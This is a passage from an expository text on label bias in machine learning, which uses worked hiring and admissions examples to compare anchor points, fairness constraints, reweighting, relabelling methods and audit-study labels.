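An anchor point is a case whose true label is practically certain from its features. If a developer knows that every applicant in group b with a particular qualification deserved an interview, the share of them that the panel rejected gives the error rate. A rejection rate of 40 percent would support World 1, and a rate of zero would support World 2. Like the earlier examples, this assumes that the error rate is the same for all deserving members of the group. If the panel treated only the group's outstanding candidates fairly, a developer who used them as anchor points could wrongly conclude that it had treated everyone fairly.

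Some methods look for anchor points in the data. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove that the recorded labels set an upper limit on the error rate. In the panel's records, 55 percent of the applicants in group b with high grades have a negative label. The panel can't have rejected more than 55 percent of the deserving applicants in group b, because then it would have rejected more than 55 percent of the group at every grade level. Liu and Tao use the limit itself as their estimate, on the grounds that real data easily reach it. The estimate is correct if every applicant in group b with high grades was deserving.

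In the two-worlds example, this assumption is false in both worlds. The method estimates a 55 percent error rate for group b, but the true rate is 40 percent in World 1 and zero in World 2. It also estimates that the panel rejected 25 percent of the deserving applicants in group a, where the panel made no mistakes. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) assumes that anchor points exist for every class and states that its algorithm has no theoretical guarantee without them.

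Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that cases with very similar features share the same true label, so they do not need to be certain about any particular case. Any disagreement among the recorded labels of similar cases must then come from error, and the pattern of agreement among close neighbors reveals the error rates. They tested this on pictures, including photographs of clothing with labels that people had assigned. The assumption is reasonable there, since two nearly identical photographs of a coat both show a coat. But applicants with the same grades can differ in whether they deserve an interview, and in World 2 they do, because only some have a license. Assuming that similar applicants share a true label would rule out World 2 before anyone had looked at the data.

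### If decision-makers disagree

An employer can learn more from records that show who made each decision. Suppose two recruiters had screened the applicants instead of a panel, and the employer had assigned applications to them at random. Both invited 50 percent of group a. The first invited 20 percent of group b and the second 40 percent, which still averages 30 percent. Random assignment gave them equally deserving applicants on average, so with enough applications the 20-point difference must come from the recruiters. At least one of them was wrong about some people in group b, so the employer can reject World 2, where every label was right.

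The employer still can't tell which recruiter was closer to the truth. If half of group b deserved an interview, both were too harsh. If 20 percent did, the first recruiter may have been right about everyone and the second too generous. If both recruiters had invited 30 percent, the comparison would have shown no difference, and World 1 and World 2 would both remain possible.

The method depends on random assignment and good records. If one recruiter had handled the jobs that needed a driving license, the difference could have come from the jobs. In Cowgill's model of recruitment, the engineer sees candidates' characteristics and whether they received an offer, but not the passing moods and distractions that made recruiters inconsistent. The engineer therefore can't use that inconsistency to separate the recruiters' bias from the candidates' quality.

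### If experts agree

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on the idea that labels are more trustworthy when several experts agree on them. Usually only one expert has assessed each case, so the method estimates which kinds of cases experts would agree on by checking whether predictions of their decisions depend heavily on any one expert. It then trains a model on the experts' decisions in those cases and on recorded outcomes in the rest. This can help when the recorded outcomes miss something that the experts rightly consider.

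Agreement among assessors is good evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that half of group b deserves an interview and that five assessors read every application. Each rejects all the undeserving applicants and 40 percent of the deserving ones. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject a deserving applicant only 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵), and about 1 percent of the applicants they unanimously reject will be deserving. If a shared prejudice leads them to reject the same deserving applicants, that share will be 29 percent, the same as with one assessor, and adding 50 more assessors with the same prejudice would not change it.

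The first set of records would contain many split verdicts, which would alert the employer to the mistakes. The second would contain none, just as if all the assessors had been right. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their data whether a belief shared by all the experts is correct. Before training on the experts' consensus, someone has to judge whether the experts had good reasons for it.

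## Fairness constraints and reweighting as a repair

A developer with good reason to think that two groups are equally qualified can build that belief into training, either with a fairness constraint, which limits the search to rules that satisfy it, or with reweighting. Both methods get around premise 2 of the argument, but the resulting rule may still be wrong about the true labels. Blum and Stangl worked out conditions under which it is right.

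### Blum and Stangl's model

The model has two groups, a and b, and b makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best rule, the one that makes the fewest mistakes about the true labels, and both best rules accept the same share p of their group. A person's true label differs from the best rule's prediction with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. The groups therefore have the same base rate, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η.

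The records for group a are correct, but bias can enter group b's records in two ways. Under labelling bias, each deserving person in group b receives a negative label with probability ν. Under-representation bias leaves some people in group b out of the data, keeping each deserving person with probability β₊ and each undeserving person with probability β₋. None of these probabilities depends on a person's other features, so the assessors are as likely to misjudge a deserving applicant with a superb application as one with a poor application.

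The best rules for the two groups may differ. If one rule suited both, the developer could train on group a alone and ignore group b's labels.

Suppose a college has 400 past applicants, 100 of them in group b, so r = 0.25. Half the applications in each group are strong and half are weak, by the standards that best predict success in that group. With η = 0.2, 80 percent of the strong applicants and 20 percent of the weak ones deserve a place. The assessors turned down 40 percent of the deserving applicants in group b (ν = 0.4), and the records include every applicant.

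| | Applicants | Deserving | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, strong | 150 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Group a, weak | 150 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Group b, strong | 50 | 40 | 24 | 26 |
| Group b, weak | 50 | 10 | 6 | 44 |

Among group b's strong applicants, the share of positive labels has dropped from 80 percent to 48 percent. Because that is just under half, a classifier trained in the ordinary way rejects everyone in group b.

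### How equal opportunity recovers the right rule

Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of recorded positives in each group. A model that accepts the strong applicants from both groups meets this requirement, because it accepts 80 percent of the recorded positives in each group (120 of 150 in group a and 24 of 30 in group b). The assessors' bias removed the same proportion of positives from strong and weak applicants, so it left this percentage unchanged.

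| Rule | Mismatches, group a | Mismatches, group b | Total | Share of recorded positives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong from both groups | 60 | 32 | 92 | 80% and 80% |
| Accept the strong from group a only | 60 | 30 | 90 | 80% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 150 | 30 | 180 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 150 | 70 | 220 | 100% and 100% |

Ordinary training produces the second rule because it has the fewest mismatches. The constraint excludes this rule, since a model that rejects all of group b must now also reject all of group a. Rejecting everyone would add 90 mismatches in group a, the larger group, and avoid two in group b. Training with the constraint therefore produces the first rule, which is the right one.

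Blum and Stangl prove that no rule in between does better. They first show that the developer can improve any pair of rules that satisfies the constraint until each rule errs in one direction only, by accepting either too few people or too many. The constraint then forces the two groups' rules to err in the same direction and by the same amount. Since the number of mismatches changes linearly with that amount, the minimum has to lie at the best rule or at one of the two extremes, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. Two inequalities exclude the extremes:

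(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

With the college's numbers, and β₊ = β₋ = 1 because nobody is missing, the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. These are the margins between the majority and minority labels when the two groups are pooled. The strong applicants have 144 positive labels and 56 negative ones, a margin of 88 among 200 people, or 0.44. The weak applicants have 164 negative labels and 36 positive ones, a margin of 0.64. The majority label is correct in both cases because the correct labels in group a outweigh the biased ones in group b.

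The inequalities are tight. If the first fails, rejecting everyone produces fewer mismatches than the best rule and still satisfies equal opportunity, so training chooses it. If the second fails, the same is true of accepting everyone. But both are easy to satisfy when group b is small. If b is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, equal opportunity recovers the best rule for any flip rate below 100 percent.

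That result assumes unlimited data. In the college example, the developer must estimate the 80 percent figure from only 30 recorded positives in group b, and with so few people, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 7 percentage points. With a flip rate of 90 percent, there would be only five recorded positives. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated the under-representation version of the model, with equalized odds as the constraint, in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. Recovering the best rule took considerable training data, even for fairly simple models. With smaller datasets and little to moderate bias, the constrained model came no closer to the best rule than an unconstrained one.

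The assumptions about the groups matter at least as much as the sample size. If only 30 percent of group b's applications were strong and every label was correct, the best rule would accept 63 percent of the deserving applicants in group b and 80 percent in group a. The constraint would reject it even though there was no bias to repair. The constraint would also reject the best rule if the assessors misjudged only strong applicants in group b, recording 24 of the 40 deserving ones as positive, and labeled the 10 deserving weak ones correctly. The rule would then accept 24 of the 34 recorded positives in group b, or 71 percent.

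### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds also requires the model to accept the same share of recorded negatives in each group. The right rule for the college fails this test because it accepts 30 of 150 recorded negatives in group a (20 percent) and 26 of 70 in group b (37 percent). Group b's share is higher because the rule accepts 16 strong applicants who deserved a place but were wrongly recorded as negatives.

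Equalized odds requires a different rule. If the model can accept a fraction of a group's strong or weak applicants, the permitted rule with the fewest mismatches treats group b correctly, but it accepts about 34 of group a's 150 weak applicants and rejects about 9 of its strong ones. When the only bias is that deserving people are missing from the records, the negative labels are all correct, so equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity.

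Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Suppose that η = 0, that half the applicants in each group deserve a place, and that half of the deserving applicants in group b are missing from the records. The best rule accepts 50 percent of group a but 33 percent of the recorded applicants in group b. The way to equalize these rates with the fewest errors is to accept some undeserving applicants from group b.

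Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels are flipped, but their counterexample depends on people missing from the data, and flipping labels removes no one. In the college example, the right rule accepts half of each group, and no other rule with equal acceptance rates has fewer mismatches, so demographic parity recovers it. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derive two conditions for demographic parity, and the college's numbers satisfy both.

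### Reweighting the positive labels

Blum and Stangl's other repair leaves the search unrestricted but multiplies the weight of each positive label in group b by a factor Z. They choose Z so that the ratio of positives to negatives in group b matches the ratio in group a. If q is group a's base rate, then

Z = [1 − q(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − q)].

For the college, q = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, so Z = 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3. The developer can calculate Z without knowing ν, which describes the assessors, by assuming that both groups have the same base rate. Group a has as many positives as negatives, so group b's 30 positives need a weight of 70/30, or 7/3, to balance its 70 negatives.

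After reweighting, the 24 positives among group b's strong applicants count as 56, against 26 negatives, so the model accepts these applicants. The 6 positives among the weak ones count as 14, against 44 negatives, so it rejects them. Any factor between about 1.1 and 7.3 would have produced the same decisions, so the correction doesn't have to be exact, at least when strong and weak applications are this far apart.

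Reweighting is less reliable if the college ranks applicants by the model's scores. In the weighted data, group b's strong applicants have a 68 percent chance of deserving a place, when the true figure is 80 percent. A college that ranked everyone by score and had only 150 places would still give all of them to group a. Reweighting can therefore put each kind of applicant on the right side of the cut-off without reconstructing the true labels, which may help explain a disagreement in the literature. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting recovers the right decisions under labelling bias, whereas Favier and colleagues conclude that it addresses selection bias but not label bias.

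Reweighting can also miss the bias when some labels are wrong and some people are missing from the data. For example, suppose group b has 120 people, of whom 30 deserve a place, and the features perfectly separate the deserving from the rest. The assessors record half of the deserving as negative, and two-thirds of the undeserving never enter the data. That leaves 60 people with 15 positive labels, or 25 percent, which equals the true base rate. The developer therefore computes Z = 1 and changes nothing. But the 30 deserving people now have 15 positive and 15 negative labels, and slightly more bias would make the model reject all of them. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule in this case.

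### The same corrections in the two worlds

The employer's records in the two-worlds example give the same factor. The panel invited 150 of 300 applicants in group a and 90 of 300 in group b, so Z = 210/90 = 7/3. With that weight, the model invites applicants in group b with middling or high grades, which is the best rule in World 1, where the panel was biased. The records are identical in World 2, so the developer would make the same correction there even though the panel was right.

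| Training | Invited from group a | Invited from group b | Mistakes in World 1 | Mistakes in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Middling and high grades | Nobody | 240 | 180 |
| Reweighted by 7/3 | Middling and high grades | Middling and high grades | 180 | 224 |
| Equal opportunity | High grades | High grades | 200 | 200 |

In World 2, reweighting adds 44 mistakes. The model invites 200 people from group b, of whom 78 deserve an interview and 122 do not. An employer might still prefer this to refusing all 90 deserving applicants in the group, but that would be a decision about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and it would not correct any labels. Asking applicants whether they have a driving license would help more than reweighting.

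Equal opportunity fails to find the best rule even in World 1. The noise there is not uniform, since applicants with middling grades are much harder to judge than the others. Of the middling applicants, 55 of the 100 in group a and 33 of the 100 in group b have a positive label. The two groups together have 88 positives and 112 negatives, so the biased labels in group b outweigh the correct ones in group a, and the model stops inviting middling applicants from either group. Group a would have to be more than 3.4 times as large as group b to prevent this. The constraint equalizes the groups partly by refusing 55 people in group a who deserve an interview. Baumann also identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

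### Extensions to other kinds of data

Sharma and Deshpande show when the result still holds if the noise varies from person to person. They observe that the bias in Blum and Stangl's model changes the probability of a positive label without changing the order of people within a group. The best classifier under equal opportunity therefore still ranks people correctly and only has to place a cut-off in each group. If each person's noise is at most δ, for some δ below one half, and the base rates are equal, Blum and Stangl's inequalities with δ in place of η still guarantee recovery. When the noise is the same for everyone, the inequalities are also necessary.

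For arbitrary data they prove a weaker guarantee, using a classifier that can decline to decide uncertain cases. Suppose it declines whenever a person's true chance of deserving an interview is between δ and 1 − δ, and its remaining decisions satisfy equal opportunity. If the same two inequalities hold, a classifier trained under equal opportunity on the biased records will agree with all of those decisions. With δ = 0.25, this guarantee covers the high and low grades in World 1, where the chances are 75 and 20 percent. It doesn't cover the middling grades, where the chance is 55 percent and equal opportunity went wrong.

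A third version covers any set of candidate models, provided that the most accurate one is fair and would remain the most accurate after small changes to the probabilities. All three versions require the target rule to satisfy equal opportunity on the true labels. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) shows that this holds at every cut-off exactly when, among people with the same true label, the probabilities implied by the features have the same distribution in both groups. This condition could fail without any prejudice, for instance if a test predicts performance better in one group than in the other.

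### Jiang and Nachum's iterative method

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume instead that the person who assigned the labels tried to be accurate but was biased against a group. Under this assumption, the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

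This assumption determines the form of the bias. Write c(x, y) for a function that expresses the fairness criterion, chosen so that its average is zero when the criterion holds. The closest biased labels then satisfy

P(recorded label y | x) ∝ P(true label y | x) × exp(−λ c(x, y)),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to" and λ is a number that measures the strength of the bias. Turning the equation around gives the true labels:

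P(true label y | x) ∝ P(recorded label y | x) × exp(λ c(x, y)).

Developers can therefore undo the bias by weighting the training examples, without changing any labels. For demographic parity with one disadvantaged group, the method amounts to multiplying the odds of a positive label for everyone in that group by the same factor, which plays the same role as Z.

To find λ, the algorithm takes these steps:

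1. Give every example the same weight, set λ to 0 and train a classifier.
2. Measure how far its positive predictions for the group fall short of the overall rate.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the shortfall.
4. Give each positive label in the group the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and each negative label 1 / (1 + e^λ), then train again.
5. Repeat from step 2. Jiang and Nachum used 100 rounds.

Blum and Stangl compute Z once, from the labels, whereas Jiang and Nachum's algorithm keeps adjusting until the model's predictions meet the criterion. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right λ, a flexible enough model and enough data, the classifier approaches the true label probabilities.

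The two models of bias affect individuals quite differently. In the college example, the assessors' bias reduced the strong applicants' share of positives from 80 to 48 percent, which multiplies their odds by 0.23. If the bias multiplied everyone's odds by that factor, as in Jiang and Nachum's model, an applicant with a 99 percent chance of deserving a place would still have a 96 percent chance of a positive label, while one with a 50 percent chance would fall to 19 percent, so the bias would mostly spare outstanding applicants and hurt borderline ones most. In Blum and Stangl's model, the first applicant's chance of a positive label would be only 59 percent. A developer usually cannot tell from the records which model is right.

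Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets with four fairness criteria each. It produced the smallest violation of the criterion among the methods they tried in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On the Adult census data, with demographic parity as the criterion, the violation fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the error rate rose from 11.6 to 30.1 percent. These error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so they can't show whether the additional disagreements were corrections or mistakes.

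Jiang and Nachum tested their method on images of handwritten digits, where they could measure accuracy against the true labels. They picked 20 percent of the training images at random and relabelled them as the digit 2. Ordinary training on these labels produced a classifier with 88.2 percent accuracy. Their method reached 97.0 percent, and training on the true labels reached 97.9 percent. This bias does not fit their model, in which a clear picture of a 7 could hardly receive the label 2. The result therefore suggests that the method tolerates some departure from its assumptions. But they also set a target for the algorithm that 2 should make up 10 percent of its predictions, a figure they knew from the true labels.

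The theorem requires the same kind of knowledge, because it assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. For demographic parity, this means assuming equal base rates. In World 2, the algorithm would raise λ until the groups had equal invitation rates, treating the panel's correct verdicts as biased.

*ProbLog4Fairness* makes assumptions about label bias more explicit. The developer writes a program that specifies the probability of each recorded label given the true label and the group. For a loan decision, for example, the developer can assume that the favoured group's labels are always correct. Writing the assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, but it lets other people read and dispute it.

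### Fairness and accuracy

Many studies report that fairness constraints reduce accuracy, but they usually measure accuracy against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a model that corrects them will look less accurate. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this on fully simulated data and on COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, where they treated recorded reoffending as the truth. They added bias to a copy of the labels, trained classifiers on the biased copy, and scored their predictions against both versions. They used demographic parity as the fairness criterion.

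The fairer classifiers sometimes looked less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored against the unbiased ones, and their advantage grew as the researchers added label bias. Wick and colleagues had removed some records from the COMPAS test data to make the groups' base rates equal. When they tested on data with unequal base rates, fairness reduced accuracy even against the unbiased labels when little label bias had been added, and improved it only once the added bias was large enough.

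A second experiment held the label bias at 20 percent and also made positive examples from the disadvantaged group scarcer in the training data. Two of the fair classifiers, including one trained by reweighting, overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The third enforced demographic parity on a large set of unlabelled people who had not gone through the biased selection, and its selection rates stayed almost equal throughout. Unlabelled records are often easy to get, since a college or an employer has every application on file, including those that nobody assessed properly. But they only make up for people missing from the training data, and the assumption that selection rates ought to be equal still needs a separate justification.

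Wick and colleagues simulated the bias in their labels. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, used a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. It likewise found that, for models trained on the biased labels, accuracy on the unbiased ones rose with fairness. But the methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. A developer who has only biased labels and picks a repair by its measured accuracy may therefore pick a bad one.

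More recent work no longer treats the trade-off as a general law. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) gives a causal explanation for it and changes the data before training to approximate a fairer world. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), on property tax assessments, notes that researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had. Neither point justifies a constraint whose assumption is false. Wick and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own results, and leave practitioners to judge whether the groups are equal in a given case.

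### Bias that takes any form

All these guarantees depend on the bias having a simple form, such as a constant flip rate. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies the opposite extreme, in which an adversary who knows the algorithm and the true distribution controls a randomly chosen share α of the training examples and can replace them with anything.

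They prove that for any learning algorithm there are problems on which the adversary can, with probability at least one half, keep it from finding the best available model. If the smaller group has a share P of the population, the extra gap in demographic parity is at least

α / [2P(1 − P)(1 − α)],

up to a maximum of 100 percentage points. With 1 percent of the examples corrupted, this comes to about 3 points when the smaller group is a quarter of the population, 11 points when it is 5 percent, and 51 points when it is 1 percent. More data does not help. The adversary can also produce a large gap while leaving the model's accuracy as high as possible, so an accuracy test would not reveal the damage.

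The proof uses two populations that differ only in a few rare cases but have different best models. The adversary plants examples that make the two sets of training data look the same, so any algorithm must choose the wrong model for at least one population. The ambiguity is the same as in the two-worlds example, except that here the adversary creates it deliberately.

That result assumes an adversary unlike a prejudiced panel, and its proof uses problems with only two available models. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that corruption need not reduce accuracy as much if the model may make some decisions at random. The model follows its ordinary rule most of the time and otherwise accepts people with a fixed probability. Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α, the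 share of data corrupted, which is as good as training without any constraint. Under equal opportunity, the loss can grow with the square root of α, so corrupting 1 percent of the data could reduce accuracy by on the order of 10 percent. Under equalized odds, even a small amount of corruption can cause a large loss. Demographic parity is thus the safest of the three against arbitrary corruption, although it fails in Blum and Stangl's model when deserving people are missing from the data. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how the records went wrong to choose the right constraint.

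## Changing the labels and testing the result

A developer can change or delete the labels that look biased and then train an ordinary model on the result, whereas fairness constraints and reweighting leave the recorded labels unchanged. Relabelling takes more detailed knowledge than reweighting, because it requires judging which of group b's labels are wrong as well as the estimate of how many that reweighting needs.

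The employer's records from the two-worlds example illustrate how the methods differ. The panel screened 300 applicants from each group, inviting 150 from group a and 90 from group b. It wrongly rejected 60 people from group b in World 1 but made no mistakes in World 2.

### Massaging

In *Classifying without Discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed an early relabelling method called massaging. The developer trains a model on the biased labels and uses it only to rank people. The developer then gives a positive label to the highest-scoring rejected member of the disadvantaged group and a negative label to the lowest-scoring accepted member of the favoured group. These are the cases closest to the decision boundary. The developer repeats the swap until both groups have the same share of positive labels.

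The employer would need 30 swaps, which would leave 120 positives in each group. All 30 promotions go to high-grade applicants in group b. The demotions go to the 20 low-grade applicants whom the panel invited from group a, and to 10 with middling grades.

Massaging lacks the true labels, so it assumes that the groups deserve equal rates and that the mistakes lie near the boundary. Even in World 1, where the groups do deserve equal rates, it corrects individual labels poorly. The panel was right about group a, so all 30 demotions are errors. In group b, the panel rejected 55 applicants with high grades, of whom 30 deserved an interview. Nothing in the records separates those 30 from the other 25, so on average only about 16 of the 30 promotions go to applicants who deserved an interview.

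### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a field method in which investigators sent out pairs of similar people and compared how others treated them. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) adapted it to existing records. For each rejected person in the disadvantaged group, their algorithm finds the most similar people in that group and the most similar people in the other group. If those in the other group have a much higher share of positive labels, the algorithm treats the rejection as discrimination, and the developer can change the label.

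Suppose the employer compares applicants by grades and sets the threshold at 10 percentage points. The panel invited 75 percent of high-grade applicants from group a and 45 percent from group b, a gap of 30 points. The gap was 22 points for middling grades and 8 for low grades. The employer therefore changes the labels of all 122 rejected applicants in group b with middling or high grades. Of these applicants, 52 deserved an interview in World 1 and none did in World 2.

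The method assumes the measure of similarity covers everything that legitimately matters. In World 2, the measure leaves out the driving license. If the records included licenses, the employer would compare license holders with each other, find equal invitation rates at every grade level, and change nothing. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) learns the measure of similarity instead of fixing it in advance, but a learned measure still can't use facts missing from the records.

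*FAIRLABEL*, by the Amazon researchers Sengamedu and Pham, describes a related approach. They train a model only on the favoured group and apply it to the other group. Where the model predicts a positive label and the record has a negative one, they change the label to positive. For the employer, this would change the same 122 labels. They tested the method on synthetic data to which they had added the bias themselves, and report that the corrections were right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for a model trained on both groups.

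They also applied the method to the Adult census data, where they could measure only whether the gap between men's and women's rates shrank. It did, but if the recorded incomes are accurate, changing the labels only made them wrong.

### Decoupled Confident Learning

Situation testing judges group b by how the panel treated group a. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, keep the groups apart, because the facts that predict a positive label may differ between them. Their method deletes suspicious labels rather than changing them:

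1. Train a separate model on each group's recorded labels, and have it estimate each person's probability of a positive label without using that person's own label.
2. In each group, average these probabilities over the people with positive labels to get an upper cut-off, and over those with negative labels to get a lower one.
3. Delete every negative label at or above the upper cut-off and every positive label at or below the lower one.
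4. Train the final model on the labels that remain.

In the employer's group b, the cut-offs are 0.36 and 0.27. The method deletes the rejections of 55 applicants with high grades and the invitations of 12 with low grades. In group a, the cut-offs are 0.60 and 0.40, and it deletes 25 rejections and 20 invitations.

*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar method and states its underlying assumption that a recorded label is more likely to be wrong if a model gives it a low probability. That is reasonable when the features nearly determine the true label. High grades don't determine who deserves an interview in either world, so the method deletes many correct labels. Li and colleagues also assume that, within a group, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. The method is weakest against a prejudice that the decision-makers apply consistently.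 If the panel had rejected every applicant in group b with middling grades, the model for group b would have learned that middling grades lead to rejection, and no label would have contradicted it.

Li and colleagues first tested their method on 10,000 artificial cases, 70 percent of them in the majority group. They gave negative labels to 40 percent of the deserving people in the minority group and positive labels to 20 percent of the undeserving people in the majority, and set the rate of other errors at 5 percent. Their method found more of the wrong labels than confident learning with one model for everybody, and a larger share of its deletions were correct. The single model was worse than random deletion at finding wrongly rejected members of the minority group. But these data suited the method, because the deserving and undeserving cases in the minority group formed clusters about four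 standard deviations apart, so a straight line between them would misclassify fewer than 2 percent.

A second test used social media posts aimed at young adults or at older people. The biased labels were annotators' answers to a single question about whether each post was hate speech. For the true labels, Li and colleagues used a more expensive measure that combined ratings on eight dimensions, such as whether a post incites violence, and left out inconsistent raters. Their method again found more of the errors than the single model did, and about the same share of its deletions were justified. It also reduced the number of hateful posts labeled harmless for both target groups. The researchers needed the eight-part measure to score the deletions, although the method did not use it to choose them.

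The table shows the results of applying these methods to the employer's records. For each repair, it gives the number of wrong labels left and the number of mistakes that a model trained on the repaired labels would make about the 600 applicants.

| Repair | Wrong labels, World 1 | Wrong labels, World 2 | Model's mistakes, World 1 | Model's mistakes, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 240 | 180 |
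| Massaging | about 87 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Situation testing | 78 | 122 | 180 | 224 |
| Decoupled Confident Learning | 30 | 0 | 190 | 190 |

Situation testing leaves more wrong labels in World 1 than the panel did, yet it produces the best model there. A classifier only needs most labels at each grade level to be correct, so a repair can leave many individuals mislabeled and still improve the model. Confident learning deletes labels instead of changing them, which is the only reason its row looks safe in World 2. It deletes 112 correct labels there, and the model makes 10 more mistakes as a result.

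### Why testing on the same labels is circular

An employer would normally choose between these repairs by testing each model on past applicants held back from training, but the same panel judged those applicants too. The panel's verdicts are the true labels in World 2, so the test gives the results in the last column of the table whichever world the employer is in. Training without any repair comes first with 180 mistakes, and situation testing comes last with 224. In World 1, the employer would reject the best model because it disagrees with the panel's errors.

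Wrong labels also distort measures of fairness. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom the model selects. In it, younger and older applicants start with 100 negative labels each. Twenty younger applicants with positive labels should have had negative ones, and the model selected 15 of them. Twenty older applicants with negative labels should have had positive ones, and the model selected 15 of those.

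| | Negative labels | Selected among them | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, recorded labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, recorded labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The gap between the groups grows from 10 to about 31 percentage points, although the model has made exactly the same selections.

Correcting the training and test labels with the same method can hide the method's errors. If the method wrongly assumes that the groups should receive positive labels at equal rates, both sets of labels will contain that error, and the test won't reveal it. A convincing test needs some information that the original decision-makers didn't produce.

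### Labels from an audit study

An audit study provides that kind of information. Researchers randomly assign the group signal to invented applications, so the groups are equally qualified by design. If employers don't discriminate, the groups should receive callbacks at the same rate, apart from chance.

Sariola and colleagues used a 2019 study of age discrimination by Neumark, Burn and Button, who sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security, and the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Although the résumés were comparable, callback rates were 18 percent lower for the middle group and 35 percent lower for the oldest than for the youngest.

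Sariola and colleagues merged the middle-aged and older applicants into one "older" group. Their data cover 38,987 résumés, and the callback rate was 19 percent for younger applicants and 14 percent for older ones. They trained models to predict the callbacks, as a company might to automate its recruiters' decisions.

Their relabelling method estimates how much age affected each callback. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, learns to predict callbacks from age and the other facts on the résumé. The researchers then ask it for two predictions about each applicant, one with the age set to "younger" and one with it set to "older":

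τ(x) = predicted callback probability if younger − predicted callback probability if older.

A large τ suggests that the applicant's age made a big difference. In each round, the algorithm takes a callback away from a younger applicant with a large τ and gives one to an older applicant whom employers had rejected. It stops when both groups have the same callback rate. On the full table, that would take about 408 changes in each group and bring both rates to 15.6 percent.

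Sariola and colleagues explain that they want to find older applicants who would have received a callback if they had been younger, which means those with a large τ. But their published algorithm selects the older applicants with the smallest τ, who would have benefited least from being younger. This may be only a misprint.

They compared relabelling with a common alternative, which deletes rejected older applicants from the training data at random until the callback rates are equal. Each model selected the 16 percent of test applicants with the highest scores. The researchers then subtracted the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's, so a positive gap means the model favours younger applicants.

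A random forest trained on the unaltered data had a gap of 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points, on the recorded test labels. Equalizing the callback rates appeared to reverse the bias, with a gap of −0.031. But when the researchers tested the equalized model on relabelled data, the gap was 0.042 in favour of younger applicants. Training on relabelled data as well reduced the gap by 60 percent, to 0.017.

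| Training data | Test labels | Gap, original data | Gap, discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized callback rates | Recorded | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Equalized callback rates | Relabelled | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Relabelled | Relabelled | 0.017 | 0.049 |

For the last column, Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates had roughly doubled, to 10 percentage points. The equalized model still seemed to favour older applicants slightly when tested against the recorded labels, but the relabelled test data showed a gap of 13.3 points against them. When both the training and test data were relabelled, the gap also grew, but only to 4.9 points.

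Neural networks showed much the same pattern, with larger gaps. On the original data, the equalized network's gap was 0.095 on the relabelled test data, more than twice the random forest's. The researchers suggest that more flexible models may be more susceptible to label bias.

Randomization made this repair possible by establishing that the callback rates should be equal. Premise 4 of the argument is right that the labels alone can't reveal this. But randomization didn't establish what the common rate should be. The researchers' algorithm removes as many callbacks from younger applicants as it adds for older ones. Another approach would be to assume that employers treated younger applicants correctly, leave the younger applicants' labels alone, and relabel about 1,190 older applicants as having received callbacks, which would raise the older group's rate to 19 percent. Randomization also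 didn't identify which applicants were denied a callback because of their age.

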